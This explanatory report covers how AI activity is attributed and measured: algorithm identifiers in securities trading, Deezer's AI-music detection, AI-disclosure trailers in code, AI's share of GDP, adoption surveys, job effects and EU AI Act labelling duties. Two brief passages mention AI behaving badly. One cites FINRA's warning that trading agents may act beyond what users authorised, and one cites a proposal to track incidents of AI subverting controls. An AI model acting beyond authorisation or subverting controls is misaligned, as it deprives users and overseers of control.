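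The trail would help less with another crash like the one in 2010. E-minis are futures, which the SEC doesn't regulate, so the trail doesn't include orders like those placed by Waddell & Reed's program or by Sarao. Investigators would still have to combine it with records from the futures exchanges. The trail also has no field identifying the algorithm behind an order. Regulators have continued to rely on the blue sheets because the SEC has allowed customers' names and other personal details to be removed from the trail.

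On November 20, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail from the exchanges and FINRA. Brokers would keep reporting substantially the same information. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC has concluded that it still needs the system, but that it is hard to run because 29 organisations own it.

### Tags for algorithms in the EU and India

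Since January 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to tell their national regulator, in each transaction report, which person or algorithm within the firm decided on the trade and which executed it. The firm chooses an identifier for each algorithm, which must be unique to one set of program code or one trading strategy and may never be reused. Trading venues keep similar records of orders, including those that never led to a trade.

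Suppose a firm's program K1 decides to sell 50,000 shares in a company, and a second program, X4, splits the sale into 500 small orders. If the orders reach the market too fast and push down the price, the regulator can ask the firm about X4. If the firm sold because of a false news story, the regulator will want to know about K1.

It helps to record who placed an order separately from what executed it, as an error at Citigroup in London in May 2022 shows. A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, and the rest went to an algorithm that sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. A record with only the label "algorithm" would have hidden that a person made the mistake.

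The division is less clear when a person and an algorithm share a task. The firm then uses criteria it set beforehand to decide which was primarily responsible. That judgment has the same weakness as the proposed count of corporate decisions made "primarily" by AI.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) announced rules for retail investors' algorithms in February 2025, and they have applied to all brokers since April 2026. Brokers register the algorithms they offer with the exchange, which issues an identifier that is attached to every order from the algorithm. Investors who write their own program have to register it only if it sends more than ten orders per second. Slower programs trade under a generic tag. If an algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can block all orders with its identifier without affecting the broker's other customers. An EU firm's private code is less useful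 in an emergency because outsiders have to ask the firm what the code refers to.

Indian exchanges had already been marking institutions' algorithmic orders, which allowed SEBI to measure how much of their trading profit came from algorithms. Its study of equity derivatives, published in September 2024, found that algorithms generated 97% of foreign investors' trading profits and 96% of those of firms trading with their own money in the year to March 2024. Most individual traders lost money. SEBI needed only totals to calculate these figures and did not have to know what any of the algorithms were doing.

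### When the trader is a general-purpose AI agent

These tags are based on the assumption that a program trades the same way until somebody rewrites it. For an ordinary trading program, a "set of code" and a "trading strategy" are nearly the same thing. But suppose a trading firm's employee tells an AI agent on Monday to buy manufacturers that look cheap, and on Tuesday to sell anything that has fallen by 2%. The code is the same on both days, but the strategy has changed. If the firm keeps one tag, the regulator will find contradictory behaviour under it. If the firm creates a tag for each instruction, the regulator will have thousands of tags that each appear once.

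SEBI's rules have this problem too. They distinguish "white box" algorithms, whose logic the user can see and reproduce, from "black box" ones. A provider of black-box algorithms has to register as a research analyst, keep a research report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. Users can't see or reproduce a language model's logic, so a trading agent built on one would be a black box. If each new prompt counts as a change of logic, the provider would have to register the agent again several times a day. If prompts count only as data that the agent processes, one registration could cover almost any trading behaviour.

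Regulators have noticed parts of the problem. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that AI agents may act beyond what the user intended or authorised, and that their multi-step reasoning can make results hard to trace or explain. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on the same few AI models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. Algorithm tags would not reveal this shared reliance because each firm invents its own, so one bank's K1 and another's 7734 might both be running on the same version of Claude.

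The tags would still show which firm placed an order, and in India the exchange could still stop a faulty agent. To explain a trade, investigators would also need a record of the model's name and version and the agent's instructions, much like the signed mandates that record a buyer's limits in agent payments. The SEC's November proposal does not seem to move toward collecting these details. The reported information would stay substantially the same, so an order from an AI agent would look like any other order from its owner's account.

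### Half the uploads and little of the listening

Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, has scanned new songs with its own AI detector since early 2025, rather than relying on anyone to declare AI use. In June of that year it began labelling albums that contain AI-generated tracks. According to a company press release of October 13, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the detector recognises the output of the most widely used music generators, such as Suno and Udio, and increasingly that of tools it has no examples from. Deezer leaves the tagged songs out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It had detected more than 42 million of them by August 2026.

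Deezer's reports over time, including the November 2025 figures in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025), also let readers calculate how many other songs were uploaded.

| Date of figures | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of all uploads | Other tracks per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
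| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – |

The number of other uploads has barely changed. AI songs have so far added to human songs rather than replacing them, although the "other" songs may include some that AI helped make or that the detector missed.

In the October figures, fully AI-generated music accounted for 1–3% of streams on Deezer. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of such music were fraudulent, meaning that bots or other automated playback produced them. If 85% still applied, genuine listening to AI songs would account for 0.15–0.45% of all streams. In November 2025, Deezer had estimated that such music made up about 0.5% of streams and that up to 70% of those were fraudulent, which would leave 0.15%. These calculations are rough because the fraud rates are upper limits, but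 genuine listening has clearly grown much less than uploads. Deezer's director of research says the same, in remarks that the law professor Salomé Viljoen quotes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Once Deezer removes fraudulent streams, the remaining listening is concentrated on a few viral tracks.

Uploads and listening diverge partly because making a song with AI costs almost nothing. Somebody can upload a thousand songs hoping that one catches on, and all thousand count as uploads. Fraudsters also upload songs in bulk. A streaming service typically divides a pool of money among rights holders by their share of plays. If a pool of €1 million covers 100 million genuine streams and a fraudster adds 2 million fake ones, the fraudster collects 2/102 of the money, or about €19,600, at the expense of the other rights holders. Two million plays of one unknown song would attract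 attention, but twenty plays each of 100,000 songs might not. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* reports that a man from North Carolina pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million with bots and hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

Deezer's policy also lowers the listening figure. Listeners find much of their music through recommendations, and Deezer doesn't recommend songs it has tagged as AI. The 1–3% share could therefore be higher on other services. Removals will also affect Deezer's later counts. In July, Deezer said it would remove AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*.

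As a third measure, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the new subscribers are not the people who answered the survey, and one track in a large collection is little evidence of what somebody listens to. Even a good detector will also wrongly flag some human songs in a large enough collection. If it flagged one human song in 1,000, it would flag at least one in 39% of playlists with 500 human songs (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). At one in 10,000, the figure would be 5%. Deezer calls the risk of a false positive "very low", as Engadget's *Deezer will let listeners completely filter out AI music* (2026) reports,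 but the 57% is hard to interpret without the exact rate.

Such errors affect the count of uploads much less. With 95,000 human songs uploaded a day, a false positive rate of one in 1,000 would add about 95 songs to a total of tens of thousands. Deezer has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its detector to other companies.

The biggest gap in the record is music that people and AI make together. Deezer plans a switch that removes AI music from search results, but Digital Trends' *Deezer will save your music feed from the flood of AI-generated songs* (2026) notes that it will cover only fully AI-generated tracks. If a singer writes the words and has Suno compose the accompaniment, the song may not be counted. In the new survey, 80% of people wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well.

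Other services mostly depend on declarations of AI use. Apple Music expects record labels and distributors to tag their own AI content, and two recording industry associations, RIAA and IFPI, are promoting the voluntary labels "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". Bandcamp bans AI-generated music. Voluntary labels could cover the mixed cases that Deezer's detector leaves out, but only if musicians are willing to use them.

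### Why producers hide AI use

Many musicians would rather not disclose that they use AI. Rolling Stone found, according to The Decoder, that top producers and songwriters use AI generators quietly because they fear a public backlash. Suno's chief executive compared the company's product to the weight-loss drug Ozempic, saying that everyone uses it and nobody talks about it.

Producers have some reason to fear disclosing that they used AI. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* (Noti-Victor, 2025) describes the criticism of Marvel Studios in June 2023, after the director of its series *Secret Invasion* mentioned that AI had generated the pictures in the opening credits. Critics called this unethical and lazy, and Marvel responded that AI had been only one of many tools and that no artist had lost a job because of it. In experiments, people also rate works lower when they are labeled as made by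 AI, even if they cannot tell from the work itself, so a producer can avoid that penalty by not disclosing.

Copyright also gives record companies a financial reason not to label a song "AI-generated", because the label is evidence against their claim to own it. US courts and the Copyright Office hold that only works with a human author can be protected. A song generated entirely by AI is in the public domain, so anyone may copy and sell it. Where people and AI both contributed, the protection covers only the human part. In 2023, for example, the Copyright Office decided that the AI-generated pictures in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* were unprotected, although the author could claim limited protection for how she had arranged them with other material. The Office has also begun to list AI-generated parts in its public register.

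Noti-Victor suggests reversing this incentive through the doctrine of copyright misuse, which lets a court refuse to enforce a copyright whose owner has claimed too much. If courts applied it to people who pass off AI material as their own, those people could also lose protection for the parts they made themselves. This would deter only owners who expect to go to court, and somebody would first have to discover the AI use.

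Search rankings can give publishers another reason to put human names on AI-generated work. Viljoen describes an AI tool that the US newspaper company McClatchy introduced in April 2026 to turn its journalists' reporting into additional articles. McClatchy wanted to publish these under the journalists' names, and an executive said that human bylines would signal "authority" to Google and improve the articles' search rankings. Journalists at several of its newspapers have withheld their bylines in protest. Viljoen expects voluntary labelling to remain weak in general, because people value human work, AI can imitate it cheaply, and customers are unlikely to notice.

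Tagging AI-generated work can give people more reason to hide that they used AI. Deezer stops recommending songs it identifies as AI-generated, and its rival TIDAL announced in June that it would pay no royalties on them. If a service applied such penalties but relied on musicians to declare their use of AI, only the honest ones would lose money. Deezer can apply its penalty without relying on musicians' honesty because it identifies the songs itself.

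### Declared and undeclared AI in software

Programmers usually record their work with Git, a program that keeps every version of a project. Each saved change, or commit, includes the altered lines, the author, the time and a short message. The message can end with trailers, lines in a standard format that other programs can read. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code adds a trailer that names Claude as co-author unless the user turns it off. The Copilot coding agent from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, commits under its own name and lists the developer who assigned the task as co-author. Anyone can search for these marks in public projects.

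Some software projects have made disclosure of AI use a rule. Contributors to the Linux kernel are asked to add an "Assisted-by" trailer that names the AI tool and the model version. An AI may not add the "Signed-off-by" trailer, with which a person certifies the right to submit the code and takes responsibility for it. Together, the two trailers record which model helped and who is responsible for the code, which few other tags in any field do. The Linux distribution Fedora adopted a policy in October 2025 that allows AI assistance and expects contributors to disclose it. Another distribution, Gentoo, has banned AI-generated contributions since 2024. A ban produces no tags, because a contributor who ignores it has a strong reason to remove them.

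Researchers can use the trailers to follow the spread of coding agents almost as it happens. In February 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Claude Code wrote about 4% of public commits on GitHub. In a January 2026 paper, Romain Robbes and colleagues looked for configuration files and other traces of agents as well as commits, and found signs of coding agents in between 16% and 23% of 129,134 GitHub projects.

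Researchers have to examine the code itself to find undeclared use of AI. Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs and colleagues did this in a study that *Science* published in January 2026. They trained a classifier on functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) that people had written before AI tools were common, and on AI-written versions of the same functions. They then applied it to more than 30 million Python commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimate that by the end of 2024, AI was writing 29% of the Python functions contributed by developers in the United States.

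| What was counted | Basis | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public GitHub commits by Claude Code | Declared, usually by the tool | Early 2026 | about 4% |
| GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent | Declarations and other traces | 2025 | 16–23% |
| Python functions by US developers | Estimated from the code | End of 2024 | 29% |

The three figures measure different things, so the differences between them are not meaningful. The first row covers one product worldwide, while the third covers one language in one country with high AI use. The second row counts a project even if an agent worked on it only once. Still, nearly all of the estimated 29% must have been undeclared. At the end of 2024, most AI help came from tools that complete a line as the programmer types, or from chatbots whose answers people paste into their files, and neither normally leaves a trailer. Anthropic did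 not release Claude Code until February 2025.

In a 2025 study, Tao Xiao and colleagues searched more than 250,000 GitHub repositories for places where developers openly mentioned using generative AI. They identified 1,292 such statements, in only 156 of the repositories.

The estimate from the code is also uncertain, because short functions often have one obvious form whoever writes them, and new models and later editing can mislead a classifier, as they do with prose. But the classifier would have to be wrong about most of the functions it flagged for the estimate to come close to the declared amount.

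Coding agents now do much more of the work, so all these percentages are probably much higher today. The gap may also have narrowed, because an agent that makes its own commits can label them automatically, while a programmer who pastes code from a chatbot has to remember to add the label. Software companies also benefit from a trailer that names their product, because it advertises the product for free in every project where it appears. Musicians' tools don't usually add such a credit, and a song that credited Suno would probably lose listeners.

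### Gatekeepers, duties and money

The three sectors differ in who applies the tag and in what happens to people who leave it off.

| | Trading | Music on Deezer | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the tag | The firm or broker, in India with an identifier from the exchange | Deezer's detector | The developer or the coding tool |
| Who reads it | Regulators and exchanges | Deezer and its listeners | Anyone, in public projects |
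| Penalty for omitting it | Fines or loss of access to the market | None, because uploaders do not have to declare anything | Usually none, or rejection of the code |

Attribution seems to depend most on having a gatekeeper that everything must pass through. Traders can reach an exchange only through a member firm, and songs can reach Deezer's listeners only through its servers. The exchange and Deezer can therefore examine every trade or song and produce a total. Software has many small gatekeepers instead. Project maintainers can refuse a contribution, but they see only their own project, and anyone they reject can publish the same code elsewhere.

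A legal duty to disclose automation helps most when the gatekeeper cannot detect it. An exchange cannot tell from a sell order whether a person or a program made the decision, so it relies on the firm to disclose this. The firm has a reason to be truthful because regulators can inspect its systems and withdraw its licence. Linux maintainers ask volunteers around the world for similar information but cannot inspect their computers. Deezer does not need a legal duty to disclose because a finished song usually contains enough evidence for a detector to tell whether AI generated it.

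Fake streams take royalties from the artists Deezer depends on, so it has a reason to pay for detection even though no law required it. Royalties and copyright are also why uploaders don't disclose their use of AI. In software, a false or missing commit trailer causes no loss that anyone can easily measure, so few people have invested in checking.

A product review website is in some ways like Deezer. It controls what appears, and false reviews damage its business. But many reviews are too short for an AI detector, so the website would have to ask its reviewers about AI use, as the Linux maintainers ask contributors, and would have just as little ability to check the answers.

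## Can AI's share of economic output be measured?

Statisticians can measure how much people and companies spend on AI and, roughly, how many use it. They cannot measure AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, in the same way. Deezer can count AI songs because it counts only songs made entirely by AI, but most work in the economy is more like a song that a singer writes and Suno accompanies. There is no single correct rule for dividing such joint work between people and AI. The available figures show that AI use is growing, but they contain little about who makes the decisions.

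### Dividing a joint product

Suppose the kitchenware shop needs product descriptions. In an hour, an employee working alone writes 6 good ones, and a chatbot working alone produces 2, because it has never seen the goods and most of its drafts contain mistakes. Together they produce 14 in the same time.

Without the chatbot, the shop's output would fall from 14 descriptions to 6, a loss of 8. Without the employee, it would fall to 2, a loss of 12. If each gets credit for what the shop would lose without them, the credits add up to 20, although there are only 14 descriptions. This happens because the 6 descriptions that exist only because the two worked together (14 − 6 − 2) are counted twice.

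The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double counting. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | Employee adds | Chatbot adds |
|---|---|---|
| Employee first | 6 | 8 |
| Chatbot first | 12 | 2 |
| Average | 9 | 5 |

The credits now add up to 14, and the chatbot's share is 5/14, or 36%. Shapley proved that no other rule meets these four conditions: the credits must add up to the total, parties that contribute equally must get equal credit, a party that never adds anything must get none, and the credits for two separate jobs must add up to the credit for both. With two parties, these conditions require splitting the 6 joint descriptions equally. The employee could object to that split, even though the conditions sound fair, on the grounds that only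 she knew anything about the goods.

Other rules give very different answers for the same hour of work:

| Rule | Chatbot's share |
|---|---|
| What each is paid, if the employee earns $25 and the chatbot costs 25 cents | 1% |
| What the chatbot could make alone | 14% |
| In proportion to what each could make alone | 25% |
| Shapley value | 36% |
| What the shop would lose without the chatbot | 57% |

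The answer also depends on what counts as a party. Suppose neither the employee nor the chatbot can produce anything without the shop's laptop. If the laptop counts as a third party, the Shapley value is 6 descriptions for the laptop, 5 for the employee and 3 for the chatbot. The chatbot's share falls from 36% to 21%, even though the work is the same.

A complete activity log could show who typed each sentence, but not how many descriptions the employee would have written alone. The shop could find that out by experiment, for instance by having staff work without the chatbot during randomly chosen hours. It would then know the 6, the 2 and the 14, but would still have to choose a rule. For a whole economy, even those numbers can't be measured, because if every shop lost its chatbot, shops would hire more writers, wages would change, and some descriptions would never be worth writing.

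### What the national accounts record

National accountants avoid this problem by following payments. They add up each company's value added, which is its sales minus what it pays other companies for goods and services. If the shop pays a US chatbot provider $1,000, the provider's sales rise by $1,000 and the shop's value added falls by the same amount, so the payment alone does not change US GDP. Any extra sales the chatbot brings in count as the shop's output. If a consumer buys the same subscription, the $1,000 is consumer spending and adds to GDP.

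Spending on data centres counts as investment. If a company builds one for $100 million and $60 million of that goes on imported chips, GDP rises by only $40 million, because GDP excludes imports.

Statisticians could total the value added by AI companies and publish the size of the AI industry, as they do for steel. That figure would be useful, but it would leave out most of what AI does for its users. It would also be hard to calculate. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that AI is usually counted within broader categories such as computer equipment, software, research and IT services. If a shop's accounting program gains an AI assistant and the price stays the same, the shop's books have no separate entry for AI.

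Work that companies do for themselves is even harder to measure. A shop that runs an open-weight model on its own computer buys only the computer and the electricity. When a company writes software for its own use, statisticians value the software at what it cost to make. If AI cuts that cost from $50,000 to $5,000, recorded investment falls by 90% before any adjustment for prices, even though the company gets the same program.

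GDP also leaves out most of the benefit of free chatbots. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to estimate this benefit by asking Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which came to roughly $97 billion for all US users in 2024. This figure is an estimate of AI's value to users, not its output, so it cannot simply be added to GDP to find AI's share.

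GDP can also miss improvements in quality. If AI helps the shop deliver in one day instead of three at the same price, GDP doesn't rise unless statisticians adjust their price index for the faster service. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) gives similar examples and asks whether economists should treat "digital labor" as a new factor of production, alongside human labour and capital. Calculations of economic growth would then show AI's contribution separately. But economists usually weight each factor by the income it earns, so the shop's chatbot would get a weight of about 1%.

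Official standards are changing slowly. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook, classes AI as software and recommends showing it separately within that category. It also treats data that companies collect and use in production as an asset, valued at cost. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that counting companies' own data this way raises the contribution of information technology to US growth between 2002 and 2024 by about a third. The paper suggests that registering AI agents would also give the national accounts more identifiable assets to count. A register could help statisticians find the agents, but valuing them at cost would not show how much they produce.

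AI's share of output, when measured by payments, can stay low even after AI has taken over a whole occupation. Suppose people translate 1,000 documents a year for $100 each. AI then replaces them all and translates 10,000 documents a year for $1 each. Spending on translation falls from $100,000 to $10,000. If Kulveit and colleagues' proposed AI share of GDP were based on payments, it would barely rise.

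### Why surveys give 18%, 41% and 78%

Statistical agencies and central banks mostly ask companies and workers whether they use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three US surveys from the end of 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Businesses | Businesses that used AI in the previous two weeks | 18% |
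| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Executives | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

All three can be right. An economy might have 99 businesses with 10 employees each and one with 990. If only the large business uses AI, 1% of businesses use it, but 50% of workers have an employer that does. In the US, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers, and they are also the most likely to use AI.

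The Census Bureau's survey has the largest sample and the most frequent results. The bureau draws on 1.2 million businesses and contacts each one every 12 weeks. About 20,000 replied to each survey in late 2025. The survey's figure for AI use has kept rising. It was 19.8% in early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and over 24% in October. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the bureau's data that the average over six surveys for businesses with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to about 40% in October.

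Two changes in wording complicate the trend. Until November 2025, the bureau asked about the use of AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and by Allen's figures manufacturers' reported AI use rose from just under 5% to about 12%. In October 2026, an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", with a note explaining the old name. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused these changes. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share saying "yes" rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

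Managers may also not know whether their staff use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that, in a supplement to the Census survey, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some employees had started using AI without a formal decision by the firm.

A firm that answers "yes" when a survey asks whether it uses AI can still use it very little. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

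Agencies have started to ask about more than adoption. The Census supplement covers 15 business functions, from marketing to human resources. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the bureau invited further comments on revising its main survey to cover AI's economic effects. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), the UK government's survey, covers the percentage of staff using AI, how often businesses use it and what they spend on it. Data on spending and hours would at least distinguish a business that uses AI to draft one e-mail a month from one that uses it to run its purchasing.

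### What AI companies can see

AI companies do not need to ask people whether they use AI, because they have the conversations. They can study these without having staff read them. Anthropic described its method, Clio, in December 2024, and uses it for the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. Suppose a shopkeeper named Maria asks Claude to reply to a complaint about a cracked lid:

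1. A model reads the conversation and writes a short description without names or other private details, such as "drafting a reply to a customer complaint".
2. A program groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. A model gives each group a title and summary, again leaving out private details. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations.
4. A model checks the remaining summaries for private information before analysts see them.

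Analysts would learn how common such replies are, but not that Maria wrote one. When Anthropic tested the system on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, the system recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. The privacy protection is not mathematically guaranteed, because it depends on models following instructions and on the minimum group size.

For the Economic Index, Anthropic matches conversations to a US government list of occupational tasks and separates "augmentation", where the user and Claude work together, from "automation", where the user hands over a task. In the first report, in February 2025, 43% of conversations were automation. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up 77% of use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software, and about half of use in its chat app. Studying only the chat app would therefore have understated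 automation by these businesses.

OpenAI and outside economists published a similar study of ChatGPT in September 2025. Software removed personal details from messages, and a model then sorted them into categories. The researchers checked the model's categories against human judgments on a public collection of chats. People were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and about 73% of messages in June were unrelated to paid work. The study covered only consumer accounts, so it excluded ChatGPT's business customers.

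Both companies' figures are more than a year old, and agents do far more of the work now. Each company has data only on its own customers, not on models that people run themselves, and decides what to publish. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's research agenda lists the main obstacles as privacy, the lack of ways to share findings, and the gap between usage data and insight into effects. A provider can see that Claude drafted the reply to the complaint, but often can't see whether Maria sent it, rewrote it or threw it away.

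Website operators and security companies can count visits by AI agents, but visits are a poor measure of economic activity. An agent that compares kettles at forty shops may open hundreds of pages and place one order. Agent visits are also hard to separate from other traffic. Imperva, a security company, estimated that automated programs made up 51% of web traffic in 2024, but that includes search engine crawlers and simple scripts. Counts of declared agents are too low because many agents look like ordinary browsers.

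### A million and a half missing jobs

AI's effects might be visible in employment even if nobody can measure its output directly. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, reported that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the actual number at about 31.9 million and the expected number at about 33.4 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the shortfall came from companies not hiring people rather than laying them off.

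The researchers name AI only as a possible cause of the gap. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that earlier growth would have continued. If the expected growth rate were 0.2 percentage points a year lower for seven years, the gap would shrink by about 450,000 jobs, nearly a third.

RAISE US also has donors with a stake in the subject. Chalfant's *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* names Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its backers. However, SAN's *Can Big Tech’s biggest AI disruptors ease the disruption?* reports that only philanthropic organisations fund its research arm.

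Researchers can get closer to identifying a cause by comparing jobs that AI could do with jobs it could not. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has listed 18 occupations it expects AI to affect. Boesler reports in *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* that employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, who benefit from growth in healthcare, it fell by 1.6%. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of new graduates with the most exposed degrees initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%.

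These comparisons make AI a more plausible cause, because interest rates alone would not obviously affect these occupations more than others. But exposure means AI could do the work, not that an employer used it. Exposed jobs also have other things in common; for instance, many can be done from home. McKinsey Quarterly cites New York Fed economists who attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. It also cites Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear effect of AI across the whole economy.

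In the Census supplement, only 2% of firms reported AI-related cuts in employment. The effect could be larger, because a firm may not count a job it never advertised as a cut. Firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to report decreases, though they may also differ from other firms in other ways.

If better attribution let researchers link each firm's AI use to its hiring records, they could see whether hiring slowed after AI took over particular tasks and compare the firm with similar ones that had not adopted AI. That would be stronger evidence than a national trend. But even if a log showed that AI had answered 10,000 customer enquiries, researchers would still have to estimate how many people the firm would otherwise have hired to answer them.

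### Who makes the decisions?

Most of these figures would look the same whether people were directing AI or accepting what it proposed. Even Anthropic's distinction between automation and augmentation does not show who decides, because a person can hand over a whole task and then reject the result, or work closely with a chatbot and follow all of its advice.

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves open |
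|---|---|---|
| Adoption rates, message counts, agent traffic | People or companies use AI | Whether they follow its suggestions |
| AI revenue and investment | Money goes to AI | What AI does, and who directs it |
| Share of tasks handed over whole | AI does the work | Whether anyone checks the result |
| Share of purchases that no person approved | AI acts without case-by-case consent | How narrow the limits were that a person had set |
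| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Whether human review works | Errors the testers did not think of |
| Output when AI is unavailable | Whether people can still do the work | Whether they would choose to |

The first three measures only show use. The others could reveal a loss of human decision-making, and hardly anyone collects them across an economy.

A Deloitte survey of 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries comes closer than most to measuring how much organisations delegate to AI. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) reports that 40% of organisations let AI decide or act without human approval to some or a moderate extent, and that at 23% it was unclear who was responsible if an AI system caused harm. But the answers are leaders' own impressions, and they don't distinguish an AI that reorders paper towels from one that chooses whom to hire.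 To use such a survey as a warning, analysts would need to know how many decisions AI makes, how much money or how many people they affect, and how often a person reverses one.

Having staff work without AI for an occasional day could reveal changes that don't show up in logs. Suppose that after three years with the chatbot, the shop's employee can write only 4 descriptions an hour alone instead of 6. Together they still produce 14, so the log and the sales figures look the same. But losing the chatbot would now reduce the shop's output by 10 descriptions an hour instead of 8, and the chatbot's Shapley value has risen from 5 to 6.

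AI companies could collect similar evidence about their own research, where the Singapore agenda says even basic measures of automation are missing. The agenda suggests comparing human and AI labour, tracking incidents in which AI subverts controls, and tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital. The spending share is the easiest to take from company accounts, but it could fall as AI gets cheaper, even while researchers hand more of their decisions to AI.

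## What does the law require, and is it followed?

The EU, China, California, India and South Korea now have laws that make companies mark or label some AI-made material. Marked items are easy to count, so they could supply some of the data that statisticians lack. But the laws mostly cover material that people see or hear, and hardly any require records of what an AI agent has done. In tests done before the newest duties began, most image generators did not mark their images adequately, and social networks labelled fewer than a third of AI posts. In experiments, labels also made readers doubt true material and trust some false material that had no label.

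### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 places separate duties on providers and deployers, the EU's term for those who use AI professionally.

| Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Put machine-readable marks in the output and make it detectable as AI-made | Standard editing help; output that does not substantially alter the user's material |
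| Deployers who make deepfakes | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | A lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| Deployers who publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text | Text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility |

Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* lists another exception to the marking duty, for lawful crime detection. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the final guidelines also exempt short outputs, translations and source code, so Article 50 will not provide the missing records of AI-written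 software.

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles an existing person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. Mondaq explains that ordinary marketing copy and obviously stylised pictures usually need no label, while photorealistic product pictures and cloned voices are more likely to need one. If the kitchenware shop has a chatbot write a long description of a toaster, the chatbot's provider must mark the text, but the shop does not have to label it. If the shop advertises the toaster with a realistic AI-generated photo, it may have to label the photo as AI-generated. A customer who uses AI to fake a photo of a cracked lid does not have to label it, because the Act does not treat private users as deployers. To detect the fake, the shop would have to look for the image generator's mark.

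The exception for edited text is wide. If its editors have reviewed the articles, a newspaper in the EU can leave AI use undisclosed, as nearly all the US papers that Russell and colleagues checked do. Under the EU's code of practice, publishers without existing editorial procedures have to name the person or company responsible and describe how they organise reviews, but they do not have to document each review. Readers can therefore find out who is responsible for an article without learning whether AI wrote it.

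### Dates and penalties

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Shortly before that date, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market before August 2 until December 2 to comply with the marking duty (Council of the European Union, 2026). The other duties had no extension. In October, an older image generator could therefore still lawfully produce unmarked pictures, but an advertising agency that used it to make a deepfake already had to label the result.

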